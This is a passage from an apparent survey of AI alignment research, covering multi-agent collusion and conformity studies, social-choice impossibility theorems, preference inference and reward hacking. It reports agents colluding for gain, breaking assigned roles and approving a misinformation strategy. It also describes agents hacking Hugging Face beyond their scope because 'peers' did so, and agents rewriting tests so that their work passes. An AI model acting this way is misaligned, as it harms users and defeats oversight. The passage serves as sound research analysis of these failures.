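In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. Training lowered the initial rate of collusion. When four colluders were enough, for example, it fell from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO.

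Over the next two rounds, collusion spread when it needed only two or four colluders to succeed, because early successes encouraged the other agents. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When six or eight colluders were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often almost disappeared.

In a third experiment, agents bargained over a number, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. Over six rounds, untrained Qwen agents and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly broke their roles, but agents trained with DPO did so at a consistently low rate. Together, the results show that experience can undo alignment training when breaking the rules benefits the agents or seems to, and that alignment can hold or even improve when it doesn't.

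### Societies cut off from people

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a society of AI agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, be completely isolated from people, and stay as safe as it was at the start.

They describe safety by a distribution $\pi^*$, which gives the probability that each possible output would have in an ideally safe system. In an isolated society, the agents' next state depends only on their present state. Let $\Theta_t$ be that state after $t$ rounds, and let $I$ measure how much information it carries about $\pi^*$. A standard theorem of information theory then gives

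$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t).$$

The agents therefore cannot learn anything new about human standards of safety on their own. But the two sides of the inequality can be equal, so the theorem does not prove that the agents forget what they already know.

The second part of the proof explains why the agents might forget. In each round they generate a fixed number of outputs and retrain on them. If they generate 1,000, a kind of output with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents become less likely to produce whatever is missing, so safe responses to rare situations would slowly disappear.

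This could well happen to a careless system, but it isn't inevitable. Without outside help, the agents could generate more outputs, practise rare situations on purpose, or keep a frozen copy of the original model to learn from. The formal result is therefore only that isolated societies of agents "typically" move towards less safe behaviour, which is milder than the headline. People can also end the isolation.

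Wang and colleagues report that safety declined in small closed systems of agents. They also examine Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents adopted an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote scriptures for it. Other agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. One agent answered a call to overthrow humanity by repeatedly posting the same compliment about its "architecture".

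These threads show that agents go along with one another, but they are weak evidence of decline over time. Wang and colleagues chose striking cases and had no comparison group of agents with human feedback. In one case, which they label a collusion attack, an agent posted a secret access key. The others joked about it, but they also warned against using the key and recommended replacing it, as a security expert would have.

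### Do aligned agents make an aligned group?

Even if no single agent changes, a group of agents may behave differently from its members. Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a system made of aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. Developers would then have to establish alignment separately for each group of agents and for the society of people and machines around it.

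*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test. It compares single agents with teams running the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for situations in which real companies had ended up facing US regulators. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software that recommends news and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

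The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In a sample of 74 proposals, human raters gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Single agents refused more often, but when Shen and colleagues left refusals out, about 78% of the ethics gap measured by an automatic grader remained.

The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and nobody put ethical limits into the instructions for each piece. Agents who raised concerns by email got no reply, and their colleagues then stopped including them. In the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation, and another reviewed and approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

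With a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between a single agent and a team fell from 0.483 to 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the business proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 for the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT models. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a team. Their results support this claim, but also suggest that better training can sometimes make good behaviour carry over.

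De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied conformity in nine language models, using 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In groups of 50, one agent at a time saw what the others thought and chose a side. If $m$ is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that an agent chooses the first is close to

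$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right).$$

β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ is each agent's bias towards the first opinion. For example, with β = 2 and $h$ = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If 90% of the group already hold the second opinion, the same agent chooses the first only about 6% of the time. Most of the group can then keep holding the second opinion for a long time, even though every member is biased towards the first. With β = 2, the group can't get stuck in this way if $h$ is above about 0.27.

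Whether real models get stuck depends on the model and the question. Google's Gemma 3 27B could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, but on renewable energy against fossil fuels it always returned to renewables. De Marzo and colleagues also showed that outsiders can change a group's opinion. When they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, the group kept that opinion after the 35 had left. That is a lot of agents for a group of 50, although they describe such attacks as needing only a small number. On the energy question, even adding 225 agents did not produce a lasting change.

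In this study, "misaligned" means only that a group has moved away from its members' default opinion. That default could be the worse opinion, and then conformity would help. The experiment therefore shows that groups can override individual leanings, but it gives little evidence about whether they become more harmful.

Großmann also cites an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared cooperative goal. When the agents could talk in private, they sometimes began to pursue conflicting goals and the group did worse, although nobody had told them to collude. But they did not always act on their talk of collusion. The evaluation group METR investigated a similar real incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One agent had noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

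Großmann concedes that none of the three studies shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore show that imperfectly aligned agents can do worse together, but not what perfectly aligned agents would do.

That depends on the alignment target. If thousands of assistants all try to book the earliest appointment at the same clinic, the booking system may collapse even though each is doing what its user wants. Other targets hold for the group if they hold for each agent. For example, if each of 100 agents never spends more than 1% of a shared budget, the group never overspends, whatever the agents say to one another. Developers can check a rule like this one agent at a time, but nobody has shown how to break down "do not harm society" into such rules.

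## Is there one stable set of values to optimise?

An AI system that affects many people needs a target that takes all of them into account. The strong claim is that no such target can be best by every reasonable moral standard. Its defenders cite theorems about voting and population ethics, and philosophical arguments that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

### Majorities that go round in circles

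Suppose three people rank three possible answers from a chatbot:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Ann and Cleo prefer answer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cleo prefer C to A. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

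In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is consistent, so if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
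- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that a similar theorem holds when the group only has to pick a winner. The problem therefore remains even if a chatbot gives one answer instead of ranking all the possible answers.

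Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to training on human comparisons. In one example, 30% of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, 45% in the order 2, 3, 1, and 25% in the order 3, 1, 2. The majorities form a cycle again, and different voting rules select different answers. Counting first choices selects answer 2, with 45%. Dropping the answer with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes selects answer 1, with 55%. Mishra concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right and that developers should disclose which one they use.

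That is good advice, but it also suggests how mild the problem can be. The Borda count gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. With 100 raters, answer 2 gets 120 points, answer 3 gets 95 and answer 1 gets 85. If every rater moved answer 3 to the bottom, answer 1 would beat answer 2 by 155 points to 145, although nobody had changed their mind about those two. This breaks Arrow's fourth condition, but the Borda count still treats all raters equally and follows every unanimous preference. *Policy Aggregation* shows that developers can use it and other voting methods to combine the goals of people who want different things from an AI system.

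Developers also see only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that a large enough sample works well for yes-or-no questions. The policy that agrees with the most sampled answers comes close to the highest average agreement that any available policy could reach in the whole population. With three or more outcomes per question, a version of Arrow's theorem applies if the model could adopt any combination of rankings.

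Restrictions on the model can remove the problem. Qiu imagines a jury that must not punish a small burglary more harshly than a large one. For the small burglar, moving a milder sentence up the ranking never breaks this requirement, but moving a harsher one up might. The changes that are always allowed all favour leniency, so they can't form a cycle. Qiu proves that if such changes form a cycle among at least three outcomes, no rule can meet all the conditions, and that without such a cycle, a rule sometimes can.

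### Counting how much people care

Arrow's theorem is about rules that use only rankings. Such a rule cannot tell whether Ann slightly prefers A to B or would be horrified by B. Suppose the three people instead score each answer from 0 to 10:

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleo | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 12 |

Their rankings are the same as before, but B now wins clearly. Eckersley (2019) suggests in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrow's theorem may therefore not apply to AI systems, which could compare how strongly different people feel.

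The totals mean something only if a point is worth the same to Ann as to Cleo, which is hard to establish. People can also exaggerate. If Cleo reports 10 for A and 0 for B, A wins by 20 points to 19, and she prefers A to B. These are practical problems of measurement and honesty, and Arrow's theorem does not show that they cannot be solved.

Adding up scores can also neglect some people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for collecting feedback. It proves that maximising the average benefit can leave one group with almost nothing, even when the budget is large enough to meet both groups' needs. Giving more weight to the neglected group can correct this. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a welfare floor for each person, such as the welfare they would get from a random model. The system maximises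 total welfare among the policies that meet every floor.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that individual rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

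If Prude may decide about his own reading, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it". If Lewd may decide about his, "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so every outcome loses to another. Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

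Mishra concludes that a model trained democratically cannot respect the private preferences of more than one person. The paper's example, about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, contains no paradox. One rater ranks the statements "it has a complicated agenda", "it is fascist", "it is not fascist". The other ranks them "it is not fascist", "it has a complicated agenda", "it is fascist". No individual right and no preference shared by both raters counts against "it is not fascist", so the model can say that.

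Sen's theorem is sound, but it shows only that the rule fails for some combinations of preferences. It does not support Mishra's claim that any such model "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". The paradox also requires people to care about what others do in private. An assistant that lets each user choose their own settings, regardless of other users' opinions, respects everyone's rights. In Sen's example, Lewd would then read the book and Prude would not. Both would prefer the reverse, but many people would consider that a minor drawback.

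### Groups that reject one another's answers

*Mission Impossible* starts from a simpler setup, in which each group either accepts or rejects each action in a given situation. A policy is universally aligned if it takes only actions that every group accepts. Habib, Xiao and colleagues argue that no policy can be universally aligned if two groups disagree about some action and the AI has to give a substantive answer.

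Disagreement between groups doesn't by itself make universal alignment impossible. It is impossible only if no available action is acceptable to all the groups. Suppose a canteen can serve pork or lentils, and one group accepts both while another accepts only lentils. The groups disagree about pork, but a canteen that always serves lentils satisfies everyone. The condition meant to exclude refusals also fails, because it requires only that at least one group accepts whatever the model does, and a refusal that every group accepts meets that requirement.

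The second result assumes "strict intolerance", meaning that there are N groups and N actions, and each group accepts only its own action. No policy can then satisfy everyone. Habib and colleagues add that maximising welfare leads the model to choose each action with probability 1/N, which makes it misaligned with every group.

But if welfare is the average share of groups that the policy satisfies, every policy that chooses among these actions scores 1/N. Choosing at random satisfies each group 1/N of the time, while always choosing the first group's action satisfies only that group, but all the time. Always choosing that action fully aligns the model with the first group, so a model can maximise welfare without failing everyone. Random choice does better only by a standard that includes fairness, such as doing as well as possible for the worst-off group.

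In the third result, groups accept actions to different degrees. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score ε. It considers a policy aligned if the average score is at least τ. Choosing at random among the N favourites gives each group

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}.$$

If τ is greater than ε, this is less than τ exactly when

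$$N > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\tau-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 0.2 and τ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.8/0.4 = 2. Two groups would each get 0.6, which is just enough, but three would each get only about 0.47.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions rule out compromise. If every group scored one additional action at 0.7, always choosing it would satisfy any number of groups. Habib and colleagues recommend asking people which answers they find acceptable, not just which of two they prefer. This would help reveal compromises that pairwise comparisons can hide.

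Different groups could also use different systems. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a proposal by Hector Zenil and colleagues for an ecosystem of AI systems in which each is partly aligned with different values and none is allowed to dominate. This could work for questions each group can decide for itself, such as how an assistant talks about religion. It helps much less with a shared decision, such as how to ration electricity on a national grid.

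### Ranking whole populations

Moral rankings can run into trouble even when nobody votes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems about comparing populations of different sizes. Eckersley presents one with four conditions, each of which many people find plausible:

- **Quality:** some population in which everyone has an equally excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
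- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for the same number of people to be equally well off, even at a level only slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

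Suppose that the excellent population has a million people, each with a welfare of 100, and that lives with a welfare of 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a billion people with a welfare of 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse than the original population.
2. Give everyone a welfare of 2 instead. If a billion is enough, this is at least as good by inequality aversion.
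3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better by egalitarian dominance.
4. By quality, the original million are at least as good as this last population.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original, and the fourth contradicts this, so no consistent ranking of all populations can meet all four conditions. Eckersley adds that learning the ranking from people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because a learned objective that gives every outcome a number will also break at least one condition.

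Eckersley proposes making objectives uncertain. One way is to leave some comparisons open. At least two of the four steps must then stay open, because any three together imply the reverse of the fourth. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four steps, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1, and at least one step has a 25% or higher chance of being broken. For a cycle of n steps, at least one has a chance of 1/n or higher.

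A system with such an objective might act only when one option is more likely to be best by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. This suits a hospital planning next year's budget better than a machine with two seconds to decide, because waiting also has consequences. Eckersley conjectures that uncertain agents would usually have no reason to disempower others, unlike powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal. There is no proof of either claim, and the one about uncertain agents is doubtful because money and computing power are useful for most goals.

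Yampolskiy quotes a similar theorem by Arrhenius among the obstacles to controlling AI. Such theorems matter for a system that has to judge how many people should exist and how well they should live, but much less for one meant to answer questions honestly, because honesty does not require ranking populations.

### No best option, or no unbeaten option

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) uses this argument against attempts to write down human values as a fixed objective. For example, a system that moderates online posts has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and on Berlin's view there are no correct weights for balancing them.

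Developers can avoid weights by keeping every option on the Pareto frontier, but the system eventually has to choose one. Spizzirri argues that it must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. Using hidden weights brings back the common scale, choosing arbitrarily gives up the claim to alignment, and asking people takes too much of their time.

The second objection is too strong. Suppose a library can afford either books in braille or longer evening hours, and neither plan is better. Adding one more book to the first plan would not make it better than the second, which suggests that the two plans are not equal in value. The library has no best option, but either plan is better than leaving the money unspent. If it chooses between them by tossing a coin, it does not pass over a better option. If the target of alignment is to avoid options that are worse than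 another available one, an AI can choose arbitrarily between plans like these and still be aligned.

When there are finitely many options and no cycles, at least one option is unbeaten. A search can start at any option and switch whenever another is better. Without cycles it can never return to an earlier option, so it has to stop, and it can stop only at an option that nothing beats. Incommensurable values therefore leave unbeaten options, even though they remove the best one. In the majority cycle, A, B and C each lose to another answer, so there is neither a best option nor an unbeaten one.

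A series of switches can leave the library worse off even if no single switch is to a worse plan. The library could switch from braille books to evening hours, and later switch back to a braille plan with one book fewer. A system can avoid this by remembering the plans it has already turned down and rejecting any plan that is worse than one of them.

Barta's argument about the Pareto frontier is also about best options. Barta allows for one exception, in which the same designs are the most capable, the most knowledgeable and the best aligned. A single piece of knowledge or power that reduces alignment would rule this out. One of Barta's candidates is a physics experiment that needs so much energy that it destroys whoever carries it out. But a system that skips this experiment gives up only a little knowledge and can still be as well aligned as any system could be. The argument shows at most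 that no system can have the maximum of all three properties, not that alignment has to suffer.

### Preferences that do not cover the future

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that humanity has no single set of values, and that even one person's preferences are too incomplete to be a precise target. On the first point, some philosophers think the ideal number of future beings is zero, while many classical utilitarians think it is very large, and no compromise is close to both.

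Second, a brain cannot hold enough information to picture the present world in detail, let alone settle every moral dilemma that might come up in future. Vinding compares asking what we want for the far future to asking what our ancestors of ten million years ago wanted for space colonisation. Predicting what people would decide if they knew more is also unreliable, because small changes can reverse their views. Vinding, for example, switched from classical to negative utilitarianism, which gives priority to reducing suffering, after reading a modest number of new arguments.

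A short rule can settle an unlimited number of cases, so limited information doesn't always mean limited coverage. "Do not kill anyone for money" applies to people not yet born and to weapons not yet invented. But Vinding is right that many future questions have no answer in anyone's present preferences. On those questions a system has no preferences to go against, and it can leave them open until people have a view. Vinding accepts that people can still build rough rules into machines, and rejects only the idea of a machine that will always do exactly what we would want.

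### Values that change, partly because of AI

People's preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Suppose a user now rates essays at 5 and conspiracy videos at 1, but would rate the videos at 9 after watching them for a month. A system that maximises future ratings will show the videos. A system that uses only today's ratings won't, but it may also never introduce the user to opera, which they would have come to love. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each one either encouraged influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious. This is good evidence that the problem is difficult, but it doesn't prove that every possible definition has one of these faults.

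The meaning of a value can change too. In one of Spizzirri's examples, developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original training did not distinguish the two. Spizzirri argues that new feedback cannot fix this because people express it in the old vocabulary. But Spizzirri describes the difference in ordinary words, so people can ask for faithful explanations once they notice the problem. Spizzirri's main conclusion is narrower, that a specification becomes a trap only when it stops responding to what happens.

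Locking values in would make today's mistakes permanent. If people had done this in 1700, machines might still be enforcing slavery. Letting values drift is also risky. *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft posted in an online discussion of metaethics, describes how filial piety in China became more and more extreme, until someone who cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent was held up as a model. According to the draft, an AI system could help thoughtful people without a final theory of ethics, by keeping them safe while they work out their values, but giving enormous power to people who never question their values is more worrying.

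Many countries handle a similar tension with constitutions that are hard but possible to amend. An AI system's target could likewise fix a few protections and a procedure for changing everything else. The procedure might be flawed, but people could use it to correct the rest.

### Agreeing on a process

People who disagree about values may still agree on how to make decisions. Gabriel distinguishes between continually adding up people's views and arriving at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement. Principles reached the second way can be legitimate because people have actively endorsed them. In 2025 Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argued that the right target for AI is the set of principles that a fair process produces. This answers the argument from disagreement, since someone who loses a fair vote can accept the result without changing their mind.

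Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, object that combining people's views only shifts the moral choices, because someone still has to decide who takes part, how to measure their views and how to combine them. Similar choices come up within a single decision. In their example, a platform is deciding whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it does well on protecting children but badly on preserving history. Keeping it does badly on protecting children but well on preserving history and on access to material in the public domain. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, only keeping the photograph is permissible, but if a single point against an option is enough to veto it, neither option is permissible.

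They are right that no procedure is morally neutral, but a procedure can still be fair. Courts and parliaments also depend on contestable rules about who takes part and how votes count, and people can challenge and reform those rules. LaCroix's *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions. Institutions have to keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and the people it affects need ways to contest the answers.

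A process can also fail in practice. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that the overhead of reaching agreement becomes unavoidable once there are enough objectives or participants, so people have to set priorities.

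### Doing what the user means

Much of this disagreement matters less for intent alignment, in which a system tries to do what its user means. Such a system needs neither a universal morality nor a ranking of every possible future. When only one person's wishes count, that person is a dictator in Arrow's sense, which is unobjectionable for personal choices such as where to go on holiday.

Arrow's problem can return when several people give the same system conflicting instructions, though an agreed order of authority can often settle those conflicts, as it does in a company. Intent alignment also doesn't determine what a system should refuse to do for a malicious user, so developers have to add limits, and people disagree about some of them. But forbidding an assistant from helping to make nerve gas requires far less agreement than ranking every outcome the assistant could bring about.

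## Can a target be learned and optimised without being distorted?

Even if everyone agrees on one target, developers still have to get the system to pursue it. They can try to infer the target from what people do, or train the system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tests a program passes. In both cases, the system may end up pursuing something else.

### Telling goals from mistakes

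A man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. He may want money and overestimate his chance of winning, or he may know the odds and enjoy the draw. A helpful assistant would explain the odds in the first case and buy him the ticket in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number for how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many pairs produce the same behaviour:

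| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks what seems best for his goal, but overestimates his chance of winning | More money |
| Picks what seems worst for his goal, and overestimates his chance of winning | Less money |
| Picks what is best for his goal, and knows the odds | Having a ticket |
| Picks what is worst for his goal, and knows the odds | Not having a ticket |
| Buys a ticket whatever his goal is | None |

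Watching the ticket buyer for longer wouldn't settle what he wants, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. Even with that knowledge, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, if he would stop buying tickets once someone explained the odds, the observer can still say that he likes having tickets only until then.

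Scientists often choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the explanation with no goal is about as simple as any can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour and this one contains almost nothing else. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so "he wants more money" and "he wants less money" are almost equally simple. These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short.

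They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the one with no goal, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, seeing an irrelevant number seems to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the result about minus signs is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

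People nevertheless work out one another's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions, called normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the two planners that pick the worst option. Training on human comparisons already makes a similar assumption, that the answer raters choose is probably the better one. This assumption can fail if most raters are swayed by a confident tone, because the system then learns that they want confidence.

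Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident play that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which explanation was right by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided they knew what the signals in her brain stood for.

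The theorem therefore rules out learning people's goals from only their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. It doesn't apply when the learner is also given normative assumptions, because its premise is that the learner has no other information about people.

### When a proxy can mislead

Goodhart's law is the tendency of measures to become unreliable once they become targets. For instance, some universities have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. In AI, reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that developers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a nerdy personality. The reward happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins, and several models began to mention goblins excessively.

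Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the idea into mathematics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward that policy π earns and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

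In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy but makes things worse. Suppose a coding agent has three policies, and the proxy is whether its program passes every test:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: write a program that works | 10 | 1 |
| B: write a program that mostly works | 6 | 0 |
| C: write nothing | 0 | 0 |

With only these three policies, the rewards are unhackable because the proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order, though it gives B and C the same value.

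Now let the agent choose at random between policies. If it follows A 30% of the time and C the rest, its average proxy reward is 0.3 and its average true reward is 3. This mixture beats B on the proxy but has a lower true reward, so the rewards are hackable. Giving B partial credit on the proxy prevents all such reversals only if the credit is exactly 0.6, which makes the proxy equal to the true reward divided by ten. If B earns 0.5, a mixture with 55% A scores higher than B on the proxy, but its true reward is lower, at 5.5. If B earns 0.7, a mixture with 65% A scores lower than B on the proxy, but its true reward is higher, at 6.5.

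Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies identically. The result also holds when considering only policies that score almost as well as possible, or only those that hardly ever choose at random.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they overlooked: the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if the agent could choose only A, C or one fixed mixture of the two. The same paper proves that an agent with the right reward but an imperfect model of the world can also rank policies wrongly, and that restricting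 it to a finite set of policies does not always prevent this.

The finite result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and developers may not choose it. Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom never ranks two plans in the wrong order. A reward for the attic alone does, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

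Hackable rewards can also be harmless. The coding agent gets its highest proxy reward by always writing a program that works, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The proxy becomes a problem if the agent has a fourth policy, changing the tests so that they always pass. This policy also earns the full proxy reward, and it may be the only one that does when a problem is too hard for the agent.

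### Missing goods and extreme errors

Two other results show when optimising a proxy leads to disaster. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world in which several goods compete for limited resources and the proxy leaves out at least one. For example, an AI system managing a farm might maximise the harvest, with no reward for healthy soil. Its score goes up as long as wearing out the soil a little more yields even one more sack of grain.

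The theorem's condition for such a proxy to always do severe damage is that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each good matters less and less as people get more of it and the goods contribute separately to well-being. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes well-being below any given level, provided that a good the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. If the soil can't get worse than mediocre, the loss is limited. The model also assumes that the system can always give up some of one good to get more of another. That may not be true of a farm whose harvest depends on healthy soil, so its manager has a reason to look after the soil.

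Rewarding a useful step as well as the goal can also distort a target. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for the goal and a small one for a step on the way. The agent can collect the small reward all the time but the large one only rarely, so it gets the most reward by staying at the step for ever.

Errors in the score itself can be just as damaging. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is large if the new model often gives answers that the original almost never gave. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how common extreme errors are.

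Suppose the original model's answers have a probability of $1/t^2$ of being scored at least t points too high. For t = 1,000, this is one answer in a million. Raising the proportion of such answers to one in a hundred adds about 20 points to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.08. For t = 1,000,000, raising the proportion from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. A model can therefore get a much higher average score with almost no KL penalty, while its answers are on average no more useful.

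This can happen whenever the errors are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error falls more slowly with its size than any decaying exponential. If errors of size t instead have probability $e^{-t}$, adding 20 points in this way requires a divergence of about 20, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed like this and independent of how useful the answers are, relaxing the penalty can make the true value rise without limit. They doubt that real errors are independent. The scores of the two fairly small reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A reward with an upper limit, such as pass or fail, also prevents this failure, but a model can still cheat on the tests.

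### From falling curves to cheating agents

The classic experiment on over-optimisation is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the language models' outputs first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

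One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at $d = \alpha/\beta$. Gao and colleagues found the formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data led to better true scores. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping the training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

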